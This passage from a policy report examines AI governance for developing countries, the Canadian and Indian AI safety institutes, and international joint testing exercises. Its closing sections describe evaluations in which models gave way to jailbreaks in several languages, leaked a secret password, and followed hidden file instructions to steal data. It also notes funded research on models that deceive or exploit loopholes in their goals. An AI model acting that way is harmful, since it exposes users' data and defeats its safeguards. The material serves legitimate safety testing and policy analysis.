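The result supports the narrower claim that the responding governments, as a whole, put skills, infrastructure and institutions at the top of the list. Tanner and colleagues give no breakdown by region or income, so it is unclear whether developing countries drove the result. They also do not report the size of the gap, which matters because a government that places safety a close second differs greatly from one that places it last.

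Capacity-building and safety also overlap. The UN panel suggests national and regional safety institutes, and technical specialists placed in regulators' offices, as ways to build capacity. If Ghana asked for money to train people to test models, the request would probably count as capacity-building, even though testing models is safety work.

"Safety" is just as hard to interpret. In a submission to the Dialogue (CCG, 2026), the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi and the Global Network Initiative asked the UN to look beyond frontier risks such as nuclear and biological weapons and give priority to cybersecurity, human rights and democracy. They also asked it to consider the people who label training data under exploitative conditions. An organisation with those views could rank safety first and still want less discussion of the dangers that led to the Bletchley summit. The consultation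 is therefore weak evidence about support for frontier safety among any group, including those that ranked safety first.

### The capacity to use a seat

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) is the most detailed comparison of governments' preparedness. Researchers at Chinese institutions wrote it, with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge as one of three co-leads. It examines 24 countries: 13 high-income ones including Canada, eight upper-middle-income ones including China and Brazil, and only three poorer ones, Egypt, Ethiopia and India, which it combines into one group.

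The researchers checked 130 yes-or-no facts about each country, using public information up to the end of August 2026. They grouped the facts into 22 indicators in six areas and graded each country on every indicator, from S (the highest) through A, B and C to D. For example, on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, a country gets at least a B if one of its institutions has published results for a particular model. Published tests of a complete system or an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with little supervision) raise the grade to an A, and arrangements for safety checks before release raise it to an S. The World Internet Conference treats S and A as "relatively stable arrangements".

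High-income countries did best overall. The two lower-income groups were well below them and at a similar level to each other, and the poorest group was weakest in technical safety, evaluation and accountability. Across all 24 countries, governments were better at attending meetings than at practical work. More than half had stable arrangements for taking part in international mechanisms, and about two-thirds had them for setting standards. Fewer than 40% had them for red-teaming and related tests, about a quarter for reporting incidents and about a fifth for controlling how developers deploy models.

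The income comparison needs a lot of caution. Egypt, Ethiopia and India cannot represent all poorer countries, and the World Internet Conference says its findings do not extend beyond the sample. With so few countries, changing one country's grade on one indicator moves the group's result in that area by 8 to 11 percentage points. The similarity between the poorest group and the middle group could easily be due to India, which has far more AI specialists than Ethiopia. There are no overall country scores to settle the question.

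The method also favours countries with large AI companies. Researchers counted the work of businesses as well as governments, so a developer's published safety tests improve its home country's grades. A "no" means only that the researchers found no public evidence, which may penalise governments that publish little online. The finding about practical work is more reliable than the ranking of income groups because it holds across the whole sample, including rich countries.

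According to Okolo and Raji, part of the problem in poorer countries is that only 27% of people in low-income countries have internet access and many of the best AI researchers emigrate. They recommend training officials, funding local policy institutes, paying for travel to negotiations and building regional centres in cities such as Nairobi, São Paulo and Jakarta. These measures are sensible, and most are cheap compared with a supercomputer. But much of the cost would fall on governments that Okolo and Raji describe as short of money. They suggest "AI development bonds" as one source of funds, but someone would still have to repay the lenders.

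### A share of the technology, and China's offer

Some campaigners want more than a seat and a trained delegation. In a statement on the Global Dialogue, published by the African digital-policy organisation CIPESA, civil-society groups called for a "CERN for AI", a network of public research centres that would give researchers in developing countries access to computing power. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has proposed a Global Fund on AI.

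Developing countries also receive offers from the two leading AI powers. *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa's AI Future* (Okolo, 2026) describes the United States and China as rivals for influence in Africa, with different approaches to building AI capacity there. China's most ambitious diplomatic offer is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organization is tentatively headquartered. Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to build their own AI industries with a partner's help, and contrast it with what they portray as an exclusive Western club.

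According to the World Internet Conference, the organisation's stated purposes include beneficial, safe and fair AI development. The chair's statement from the conference held at the same time called for technical monitoring, early warning of risks, emergency response and international crisis-management mechanisms. Its text goes further than the New Delhi Declaration, but a chair's statement comes from the host and does not commit the other participants to anything.

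In the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, specialists criticised the organisation for having few high-level signatories, no Western members and few African ones, and some described it as an exercise in appearances. They also suggested that China had done more to build other countries' capacity by releasing open models than through diplomacy. Open models let a government keep sensitive data at home, and the developer cannot withdraw them. But the UN panel warns that users can remove the safeguards and that the developer cannot see or stop misuse. Adopting open models therefore makes a country with weak defences more independent but also exposes it to more risk.

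It is unclear whether India is one of the organisation's 29 signatories, because Tanner and colleagues do not name them. India has reasons to keep its distance. It joined Pax Silica in February, it has a border dispute with China, and the new organisation competes with India's claim to speak for developing countries on AI. But India also chairs BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes China, in 2026, and it cannot run that group while refusing to deal with Chinese proposals.

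### Is frontier risk a rich-country concern?

People often argue that discussing AI-designed weapons and loss of control takes attention away from what poor countries need. Schwab and colleagues, who study AI's risks rather than its benefits, accept that for many governments, getting a fair share of the benefits is more pressing than addressing the risks. The African Union's strategy offers some evidence of what African governments worry about. Okolo and Raji describe it as covering four kinds of risk: damage to the environment, failures such as bias and breaches of privacy, wider harms such as unemployment, and threats to African values and knowledge. Their summary does not mention biological weapons or loss of control.

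Attention is scarce, and a ministry with three AI specialists cannot have them negotiate capability thresholds while they also write rules for hospitals that buy diagnostic software. Okolo and Raji add that the countries and companies that dominate AI governance often sideline everyone else's priorities, so a small state may expect to gain little from joining their discussions.

But there is little evidence that frontier safety has taken resources away from development. The best test so far was the New Delhi summit, where governments dropped frontier risk but offered developing countries only voluntary platforms and principles. If safety had been crowding out development, dropping it should have led to firmer promises of money or chips.

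*AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) makes the opposing argument that poorer states will suffer most from AI failures because they have fewer resources to absorb a shock. Its best example is a 2022 ransomware attack (one in which criminals lock up data and demand payment) on more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies. The government declared a national emergency, and the attack cost the economy about 2.4% of annual GDP. The UN panel also considers the Global South disproportionately vulnerable to misuse of AI because of its limited resilience and limited capacity to contain harm.

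The Costa Rican attack shows how badly a cyberattack can hurt a small state, but not what AI adds, since the attackers worked without today's models. The case for concern depends on more capable models making such attacks cheaper and more frequent, which seems likely. According to the UN panel, criminals already use AI to help with cyberattacks, and a government that struggled against human hackers in 2022 would have a harder time against the same people with better tools.

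Wiaterek and colleagues also argue that safety helps development directly. M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile-payment service, spread widely partly because users trusted its security. The Philippines spent more than $2 billion on the Bataan nuclear plant, which never operated, and Wiaterek and colleagues blame a failure to consider local risks. These cases make the argument plausible but do not prove it for AI. M-PESA also met an enormous demand for cheap money transfers, and a payment service is much easier to secure than a general-purpose model.

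The vulnerability argument is strongest as an argument about who should pay for safety. A safety institute in Addis Ababa could advise Ethiopian ministries, but it could not retrain an American model. But if a developer makes its model harder to misuse, the developer bears most of the cost, while every country that can access the model benefits, and those with the weakest defences may benefit most. Poorer countries therefore have good reason to demand binding duties on frontier developers, even if they would rather spend their own budgets on schools and clinics. The trade-off between the two is smaller than the crowding-out argument implies.

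### Does India speak for the Global South?

Before the New Delhi summit, Wiaterek and colleagues thought India was well placed to advance developing countries' priorities because of its 2023 G20 presidency and its work on digital public infrastructure (shared, state-backed systems for services such as identity and payments). They hoped India would use the summit to include more countries in decisions and renew the focus on advanced AI risks. India brought in more participants, but the summit did not renew the focus on those risks.

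Some African organisations were also disappointed by the first result. CIPESA's *India AI Impact Summit* calls the summit a missed opportunity for Africa's voice. Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* credits India with new ways for researchers and civil society from developing countries to take part, but finds that these have not yet given them real influence over decisions.

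India's interests also differ from those of smaller states. Its huge market and its own AI companies let it bargain directly with Washington, as it did over Pax Silica, but Togo and Nepal lack that leverage. A deal that secures American chips for Indian data centres may bring them no benefit.

India pursues its own interests, as every government does. These overlap with the interests of other developing countries on cheap access to computing, local languages and AI in public services, so India can speak for many of them on those subjects without much pretence. The overlap is smaller when a demand would annoy a frontier developer or the US government, because India has investment to lose. Binding safety duties are such a demand, so other developing countries would be unwise to leave that subject to India.

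CIPESA recommends that African governments form common negotiating positions based on the African Union's strategy and strengthen the regulators who would have to defend them. The next two opportunities to present these positions are the second session of the Global Dialogue, scheduled for May 2027 in New York, and the Geneva summit a month later.

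## How do the Canadian and Indian safety institutes work?

The Canadian and Indian safety institutes mainly fund outside researchers to study AI. Canada's institute also runs some tests, while India's asks universities and companies to build tools for Indian conditions. Neither can force a developer to hand over a model or delay a release. The UK AI Security Institute also lacks this power, but several large developers have promised to let it check their models before release. Canada and India have no commitments as broad.

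### How Canada set up its institute

François-Philippe Champagne, then Canada's innovation minister, raised the idea of a safety institute at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. The federal budget set aside C$50 million for it in April 2024, and the institute opened on 12 November 2024, as Hemmadi reported in *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute* (2024). The money covers five years, according to *Question Period Note* (2025), a ministerial briefing from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. That averages C$10 million a year.

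The Canadian AI Safety Institute is part of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal innovation department, where an office coordinates policy and deals with foreign partners. Most of the research takes place elsewhere. The department gave C$27 million to CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, to fund projects that academics propose. The National Research Council, a federal research organisation, carries out projects that the government chooses. *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (Brooks, 2024) gives cybersecurity and national security as examples of the government's priorities.

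More than half of the original budget thus went to research that ministers do not direct. This partly protects the scientists from political pressure. It also let Canada start quickly, because the country already had three large AI research institutes (Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton). But university grants do little to help the government itself test a model at short notice.

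The choice of department also creates an awkward incentive, because the same ministry wants to raise the share of Canadian businesses using AI from 12% today to 60% by 2034. Champagne presented the institute as a way to build trust and so encourage adoption. Catherine Régis, who co-directs CIFAR's research programme, sees no conflict, arguing that people will not adopt AI they think is unsafe. Her argument holds for faults that customers notice, such as leaked data or wrong answers. It applies much less to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because a firm that uses the model to sort invoices has no commercial reason to care about that risk.

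### How a research project gets its money

Academics apply to CIFAR through open calls. Proposals for the first round were due on 27 February 2025 (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*), and CIFAR announced ten winners on 4 June. Each "Catalyst" grant was worth C$100,000 for one year and could support up to two postdoctoral researchers. CIFAR also funds "Solution Networks", larger teams that can receive up to C$700,000 over two or three years. The first two started in November 2025. One studies fake evidence in the justice system, and the other studies how models treat speakers of minority dialects.

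A research council advises CIFAR on the programme. It began with eleven members, including Régis, a health-law scholar at the Université de Montréal, and her co-director Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto. The others came from the three AI institutes, the National Research Council, the University of British Columbia and CIFAR. CIFAR told applicants for the open seats that the council would meet monthly by video call. The programme used the international scientific report on AI safety, led by Yoshua Bengio, to set its first priorities.

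Bengio also won one of the first ten grants. Overlaps like this are hard to avoid in a small field, but they are a good reason to publish how reviewers rank proposals. CIFAR's grant announcements describe the winning projects at length but don't explain why they won.

Researchers generally have to make their work public, and Régis said that each project would include plans for reaching people outside science. The department wants guidance and tools that the rest of the government can use. Some projects have an intended user from the start. CIPHER, led by Matthew Taylor of the University of Alberta and Brian McQuinn of the University of Regina, combines AI with human experts to detect foreign interference online. The team plans to give the tool to a worldwide network of civil-society organisations.

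CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million to twelve projects in 2025 (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*). It committed another C$1 million to four projects in February 2026 and slightly more than C$1 million to eight projects in March. By then, sixteen months after the launch, it had committed roughly C$4.5 million to 24 projects, about a sixth of its C$27 million. Some of the rest may already be in use, because the C$27 million also helps the three AI institutes hire safety scientists. Amii built a five-person trust-and-safety team in 2025 (Lefaivre Škopac, 2026, *Amii Trust & Safety*).

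Lowey compares the C$27 million with Amazon's capital spending, which the company expected to average about US$25 billion a quarter in 2025, mostly for AI. At that rate Amazon would spend the programme's entire budget in less than two hours. Régis called the gap "certainly a challenge" and did not think there were easy solutions. Checking a model costs much less than building one, so public researchers do not need to match this spending, but they still need enough computing power for serious experiments. Papernot said that even the government's C$2 billion plan for AI computing was "really just keeping us afloat".

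### Which risks do Canadian researchers study?

Papernot and Régis chose to start the programme with known and emerging risks, such as deepfakes, misinformation, privacy breaches and discrimination. They postponed work on the possibility that AI far more intelligent than people could threaten humanity's survival. Elissa Strome, who runs the national AI strategy at CIFAR, also considered bias and disinformation urgent, but she had said at the launch that the institute "can't ignore" existential risks.

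The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute started with present harms, which was a defensible use of a small budget because researchers can measure these harms now and Canadians already suffer from them. But the institute grew out of the Bletchley summit, which was about frontier risk, and its mandate includes systems that "may be dangerous or hinder human oversight" as well as impersonation and fraud.

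In practice, the first ten grants already mixed the two kinds of risk, as the descriptions by Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*, make clear. Several dealt with problems that would matter more as models became more capable:

- Bengio is training AI to infer the hidden reasons behind a piece of text and judge how plausible they are. The long-term goal is a guardrail that monitors AI agents.
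- Gauthier Gidel of Mila is automating the search for inputs that get past a language model's safeguards, so that developers can find the weaknesses sooner.
- Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto wants to turn documents such as training manuals into formal rules that people can read and that AI agents have to follow.
- Alán Aspuru-Guzik, also in Toronto, is designing safety systems for chemistry laboratories that run themselves. They include a recorder like an aircraft's black box and a simulated copy of the laboratory for monitoring conditions.

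By January 2026, CIFAR was listing the loss of human control over increasingly autonomous systems among the programme's concerns. A month later it funded four projects on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Each receives C$165,000 for a year, with a possible second year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). The projects are Canada's part of an international fund that the UK institute leads.

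One of the four, by Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta, addresses a basic weakness of safety testing, which is that it can miss rare failures. Suppose a model gives dangerous help once in every ten million requests. A tester who tries 100,000 prompts has a 99% chance of seeing no failure, yet a service that handles a billion requests would fail about a hundred times. Jiang plans to adapt statistical methods for rare events so that testers can estimate such failure rates and compare models. These methods would help any safety institute, including those with much better access to developers.

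Linglong Kong, also at Alberta, asks whether further training after release can reliably correct a model that has started to deceive people or exploit loopholes in its goals. If it cannot, regulators should be wary of a developer's promise to fix problems later. Zhijing Jin in Toronto is using game theory to seek provable guarantees for groups of AI agents that work together. Yonatan Kahn, also in Toronto, generates artificial particle-physics data with a known structure so researchers can check whether a model has learned that structure or only a shortcut.

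The next round of funding returned to society and politics. Davidson's *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (2026) describes eight projects, including work on Indigenous control of data, how repeated conversations with a chatbot change voters' opinions, and false empathy in medical chatbots. Another would develop standards for certifying AI in professional roles, similar to licensing for doctors. Between a third and two-fifths of the 24 projects now concern alignment, human oversight or attacks on models' safeguards, depending on how they are classified. The focus has widened since 2025, but the programme still spends much of its money on present harms.

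Few results are public, and CIFAR's announcements mostly explain what researchers intend to do. Its summary of 2025 highlights CIPHER, a Mila studio that works on the dangers of companion chatbots, and a Vector Institute study of the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading models, without giving their findings. This was understandable in January 2026, when the first grants were about half finished. Those grants should have ended by mid-2026, so CIFAR now has less excuse for describing projects only by their aims.

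### Does the Canadian institute see models before release?

The Canadian institute's mandate included testing models from the start, but in November 2024 a senior official told Hemmadi that the government had not decided whether to ask for models before their release. The department's briefing later listed 13 government-directed projects with the National Research Council. They cover deepfake detection, safe robots, the risks of autonomous AI agents, and new benchmarks and evaluations. The institute has also tested models jointly with its foreign counterparts.

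The Canadian institute's clearest agreement with a developer is a memorandum of understanding with Cohere, which is not a frontier developer. The department says the agreement covers safety research and testing, which may or may not include unreleased models. Before the institute opened, Cohere's head of government affairs, Melika Carroll, argued that start-ups would be more willing to take part if tests focused on customers' concerns, such as privacy, security and bias. Her argument was reasonable for a company with limited staff. But one weakness of voluntary testing is that an institute that depends on a company's goodwill will find it easier to run tests that help the company sell its product.

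Canada got information from OpenAI, a much larger developer, after a mass shooting. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter from ChatGPT over worrying conversations but had not alerted the police, and the shooter had evaded the ban with a second account. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, met OpenAI's chief executive in March. He warned the company to "protect our children or the hammer comes down" (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*). The government then said it would ask the institute to examine OpenAI's model and give the minister technical advice.

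On 10 April Solomon announced that the institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report. These are presumably the company's procedures, such as how employees identify dangerous users and when they call the police. An expert could learn a lot from them about the failure at Tumbler Ridge, but very little about whether the next model can help with a cyberattack. The report does not appear to have come out by early December.

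The episode is still evidence that a middle power can get information from a frontier developer without a law requiring it. Solomon was preparing a bill on online harms and had told the company that all options were open, so OpenAI had reason to cooperate. But Canada got this access only after eight people had died, and a safety institute should be able to ask such questions earlier.

Canada's best-known access to a restricted model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, came through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security rather than its safety institute. The centre was a sensible choice for a cybersecurity model. Anthropic had limited the model's release because hackers might exploit it. Canada gained access in June 2026, when the company expanded the release from about 50 organisations to roughly 200, as BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model* reports.

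Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published in June 2026, commits C$50 million to expand the institute's work on emerging risks, technical research and "transparent evaluations of AI models". If this is in addition to the original C$50 million, as the word "expand" suggests, total commitments have doubled to C$100 million. The strategy does not specify how many years the new money covers, so the current annual budget is uncertain. The strategy also offers C$130 million to turn AI research into businesses, according to *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026).

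### How India's institute works

India announced its institute at the end of January 2025. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) says the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, would "incubate" it. The institute belongs to the mission's "Safe and Trusted AI" pillar, and the mission also pays for computing and training. At about the time of the institute's announcement, Vaishnaw, the technology minister, announced more than 18,000 graphics processors for Indian AI developers.

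The IndiaAI Safety Institute uses a hub-and-spoke model, in which a central hub sets the agenda and assigns tasks to partner institutions according to their strengths. Each partner creates an "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell" to do its share, and the hub can change the tasks as needs change. The IndiaAI call for partners opened in May 2025 and closed in July after an extension. Universities, research bodies, companies, start-ups, trusts and government agencies could apply if they had expertise in AI and the necessary equipment.

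The partners are responsible for developing Indian tools and benchmarks for reducing AI risks, writing frameworks and guidelines suited to India, training people, and preparing the country for "next-generation AI systems". The last is closest to frontier safety, but IndiaAI describes it in only one line.

This structure suits a large country with many engineering colleges. A university in Tamil Nadu can test a chatbot in Tamil more cheaply and probably better than a central office in Delhi could. The structure also leaves each cell with only a small share of the responsibility. If a new model appeared with alarming abilities, the hub would have to find a cell with the right people and equipment, agree on a task and get the developer to cooperate.

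Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Safety Institute* argued in December 2024 that a hub-and-spoke design could work well if the spokes included civil society as well as universities and businesses. The rules allow this, since many Indian charities are legally trusts. But requiring AI expertise and equipment gives engineering departments and companies a big advantage over, say, a group that represents farm workers.

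India began funding safety projects before it had an institute. The IndiaAI Mission chose eight projects in October 2024. According to NDTV, the winners included the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs) in Jodhpur and Roorkee, the National Institute of Technology in Raipur and the Defence Institute of Advanced Technology in Pune. The projects include work on machine unlearning (removing particular information from a trained model), reducing bias, privacy tools and auditing algorithms.

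A second call drew more than 400 proposals, and a technical committee selected five in October 2025, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office. Three of the five projects detect deepfakes or other forgeries, including Saakshya, a joint project of IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras. Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI selects 5 projects to advance safe and trusted AI in country* describes the other two as a study of gender bias in language models for agriculture and a set of tools for penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses.

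The agricultural project shows that the institute can test for problems a developer in San Francisco is unlikely to check for, such as a model giving worse advice to women who farm in India. Millions of people there could come to depend on AI farming advice. The penetration-testing tools are closest to frontier safety because testers could use them on any powerful model they can access. None of the thirteen projects seems to address biological weapons or loss of control directly.

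Official sources describe the Indian institute's design much better than its results. IndiaAI's call for partners states only who could apply, so the project lists better show which universities take part in the wider programme. In March 2026, more than a year after the announcement, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) still described tools and frameworks as under development. Testing frontier models is not the institute's main role.

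### How do they compare with the UK institute?

| | Canadian institute | Indian institute | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | C$50 million over five years from 2024; a further C$50 million promised in 2026 | Project grants through the IndiaAI Mission | Leads an international fund for alignment research, to which Canada has committed C$1 million |
| People | A government office, the National Research Council and more than 55 experts in CIFAR's programme | A central hub, with cells at partner institutions | Government specialists in testing and evaluation |
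| Access to models | Agreement with Cohere; OpenAI's "protocols" | Publishes methods for others to apply | Eight developers promised pre-release checks in 2023 |
| Power over developers | None | None | None; companies submit models voluntarily |

The difference in access is real but easy to exaggerate, because a company's promise of access depends on its continuing interest in keeping it. Eight major developers agreed at Bletchley to let the UK institute check their products before launch, but Hemmadi reported that a year later the institute had had trouble getting those products.

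American officials have gone further with voluntary agreements. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release, while OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated earlier agreements. The centre had by then completed more than 40 assessments, some of unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The companies had a strong reason to agree. Reports that the Trump administration was considering government clearance for new models had appeared a day earlier, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

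A safety institute can get early access without legal power if its government could plausibly impose something worse on developers. The US government can make that threat to every American developer. The Canadian government made a smaller threat after Tumbler Ridge and got documents. India has a far larger market than Canada to bargain with, but its government has given its institute a different job.

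Developers also object to new requests because each round of tests takes staff time. The leading companies have urged safety institutes to share the work so that developers do not have to submit to testing by every institute. A company that has already shown its model to American and British testers gains little from repeating the process in Ottawa or Delhi. Canada's best chance of learning about unreleased models may therefore be through an ally.

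In October 2026, Solomon went to London to renew Canada's agreement with Britain on AI security. According to *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2026), the Canadian and British institutes will regularly exchange information on frontier capabilities and evaluation methods. They can pass sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States that does not include India.

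The agreement says only that the two governments are "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. They had already promised measures for exchanges and secondments in May 2024, in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*. The ministers do not mention any British testers working in Ottawa in the two years since, so such secondments probably have not happened.

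### What can an institute do without access or legal power?

A safety institute can test models after release. Anyone can send questions to a public chatbot, and researchers can download an open model and examine it as closely as their equipment allows. The Vector Institute's study of 11 models is broadly this kind of work. Such tests come too late to change the first release, but they can warn hospitals, banks and ministries before they buy. They also give the developer a public reason to fix the next version.

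Canada and India have an advantage in tests that large developers neglect. An Indian team may find a dangerous failure in Telugu or Bengali that testers in California would miss. The Canadian project on dialects could find similar failures that affect minority communities. A developer may be more willing to share a model with an institute that offers this knowledge than with one that repeats British tests.

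Institutes can also make other people's tests more useful. In July 2026 the Canadian institute published advice on what information evaluators should share. A safety score means little unless readers know which version of the model the testers used, what they asked it and how they judged the answers. If evaluators reported their results in a common format, a small government could compare them without paying for its own tests.

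Papernot has suggested that research could shift some of the cost of testing to developers. Cryptographic methods might let a company prove, at its own expense, that its system has a certain property. Regulators would then need less public money and possibly less access. But someone would still have to require the proof, and neither institute can do so by itself.

The grants also train researchers. The first ten Catalyst projects could support up to twenty postdoctoral researchers, and Régis and Papernot hope that regulators will be able to draw on their expertise. Canada risks losing these researchers to American companies, which hired many of the scientists behind deep learning. Even so, a safety researcher who moves from Toronto to a frontier developer may do more to make its models safe than Canada could from outside.

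Finally, an institute can advise people who have powers it lacks. Ministers can propose laws, and departments can refuse to buy a model that has failed a test. Canada's strategy includes a certification scheme for trustworthy AI products, which will need credible tests. The unpublished report on OpenAI could be just as important. If the institute explains publicly what the company knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting and which procedures failed, Parliament could turn its findings into legal duties, and other governments could ask OpenAI the same questions.

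## What do countries gain by testing and researching together?

Countries that test AI models together have so far improved their tests more than the safety of the models. A network of ten government bodies, including Canada's but not India's, has run three joint exercises since 2024. The results suggested that safeguards are often weaker in languages other than English, and that automatic scoring misses many of the failures. Governments and developers have included some of these lessons in their guidance for testers. It is much harder to show that the exercises affected a particular model or release.

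### Who belongs to the Network

In November 2024, safety institutes and similar government offices from ten jurisdictions launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The ten were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States was the first chair, according to NIST, the American standards agency. India had no institute at the time and announced one ten weeks later.

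India has not joined since. The Network still had its ten original members when it met in Seoul in July 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Members had planned to meet at India's summit that February, but no Indian body appears among the participants in the joint exercises, even though the languages tested included Hindi and Telugu.

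Membership would probably place few obligations on India. The founding mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes a forum with four areas of work (research, testing, guidance and inclusion) and qualifies its plans for each with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". It contains no voting rule and gives no member power over another. Members made governance decisions in Vancouver in July 2025, at a meeting hosted by the Canadian institute, but Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada does not give the terms of those decisions.

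Members with staff to spare lead projects, and others join them. Singapore led the second joint exercise and half of the third. Canada and Australia lead the Network's research on AI-generated content. A middle power can therefore gain influence in the Network by doing this work, even if it has no frontier developer or large market.

Kenya is the only African member. In *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure*, a review for a Delhi research centre and the Global Network Initiative, Sengupta (2026) calls its inclusion "significant symbolic progress" but warns that shared tests may not reflect the diversity of languages, cultures and incomes. Kenya's role has been more than symbolic, since it wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise.

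The Network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, but these reasons are too general to explain the new name. Politics is a likelier reason, because Britain and the United States had already removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes.

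According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), US participation in the Network aims to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A week after NIST published this statement, the White House adviser Kratsios was in New Delhi, where he rejected global governance of AI. Accepting a blander name for the Network may have been worthwhile for the other members if it helps to keep American testers involved.

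### What the joint exercises found

| Exercise | Listed participants | Models | Languages | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, late 2024 | US, UK and Singapore, with advice from other members | Llama 3.1 405B | English, plus one test in 14 languages | Maths, reading and general ability |
| Second, 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea, UK | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Ten | Safeguards against harmful requests |
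| Third, 2025 | The same nine | Two unnamed models | Nine | AI agents: fraud, data leaks and cybersecurity |

The first exercise was a trial run on Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. Three institutes gave it the same public set of school maths problems, with eight worked examples before each question. Singapore scored the model at 89.9%, Britain at 94.8% and the United States at 96.4%. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the teams compared their code and transcripts and traced the gap to different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and differences in how their software extracted the final answer. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

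That six-point error would matter in a regulation. If the law had required a score of 92%, the same model would have failed in Singapore and passed in Washington.

On a reading test, debugging could not remove the gap between the American and British teams' scores. The American team spent more time improving its instructions and had the model reason step by step, and it scored 82.7, while the British team used basic instructions and scored 73.3. Neither score is wrong, but they are useful for different purposes. A tester worried about misuse needs to know the most a model can do in skilled hands, whereas a hospital needs to know how the model will perform in its staff's everyday use.

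The second exercise was the first to focus on safeguards. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated 699 English prompts, in full or in part, into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. A third model judged the answers automatically, and human annotators then checked its judgements.

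On average, people judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were mostly a little worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15% of it. Jailbreaking was the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of the jailbreak attempts acceptably. On privacy, however, English did worse than several other languages.

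The automatic judge was least reliable in some of the languages where testers most need help. It disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of the labels in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Most often, the model had given a warning followed by harmful advice, and the judge had treated the warning as sufficient. In a French test, a model that had to keep the password "Delta012" secret replied that it could not reveal the password but could confirm that it was not "Delta012". The judge recorded this as a successful defence, even though the reply contained the password.

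Canada's institute contributed the work on Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu, all of which have communities of speakers in Canada. Its Farsi annotator found 21 cases, all missed by the judge, in which the English answer was acceptable but the Farsi one was not. When asked about a neighbour making unlicensed guns, a model advised users in English to avoid contact and report it, but in Farsi it suggested talking to the neighbour. In another case it refused to reveal defence secrets but recommended sending such information through messaging apps like Telegram.

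In the third exercise, the institutes tested AI agents instead of chatbots. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each language on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were innocent but required the agent to read a file containing a hidden instruction to steal data. All the tools were simulated, so no real money could move. Britain led a separate set of cybersecurity tests, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran them, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

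The agents passed far fewer of the fraud and leakage tests than the chatbots had in the second exercise. One averaged about 46% across the languages and the other about 23%. The testers also counted it as a failure when an agent refused an innocent task or could not use its tools to do it, so the first agent did not necessarily cause harm in more than half of its tasks. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks failed in execution. The scores therefore combine harmful behaviour with incompetence, which have different remedies. A more capable agent might pass more of the innocent tasks but also complete more of the criminal ones.

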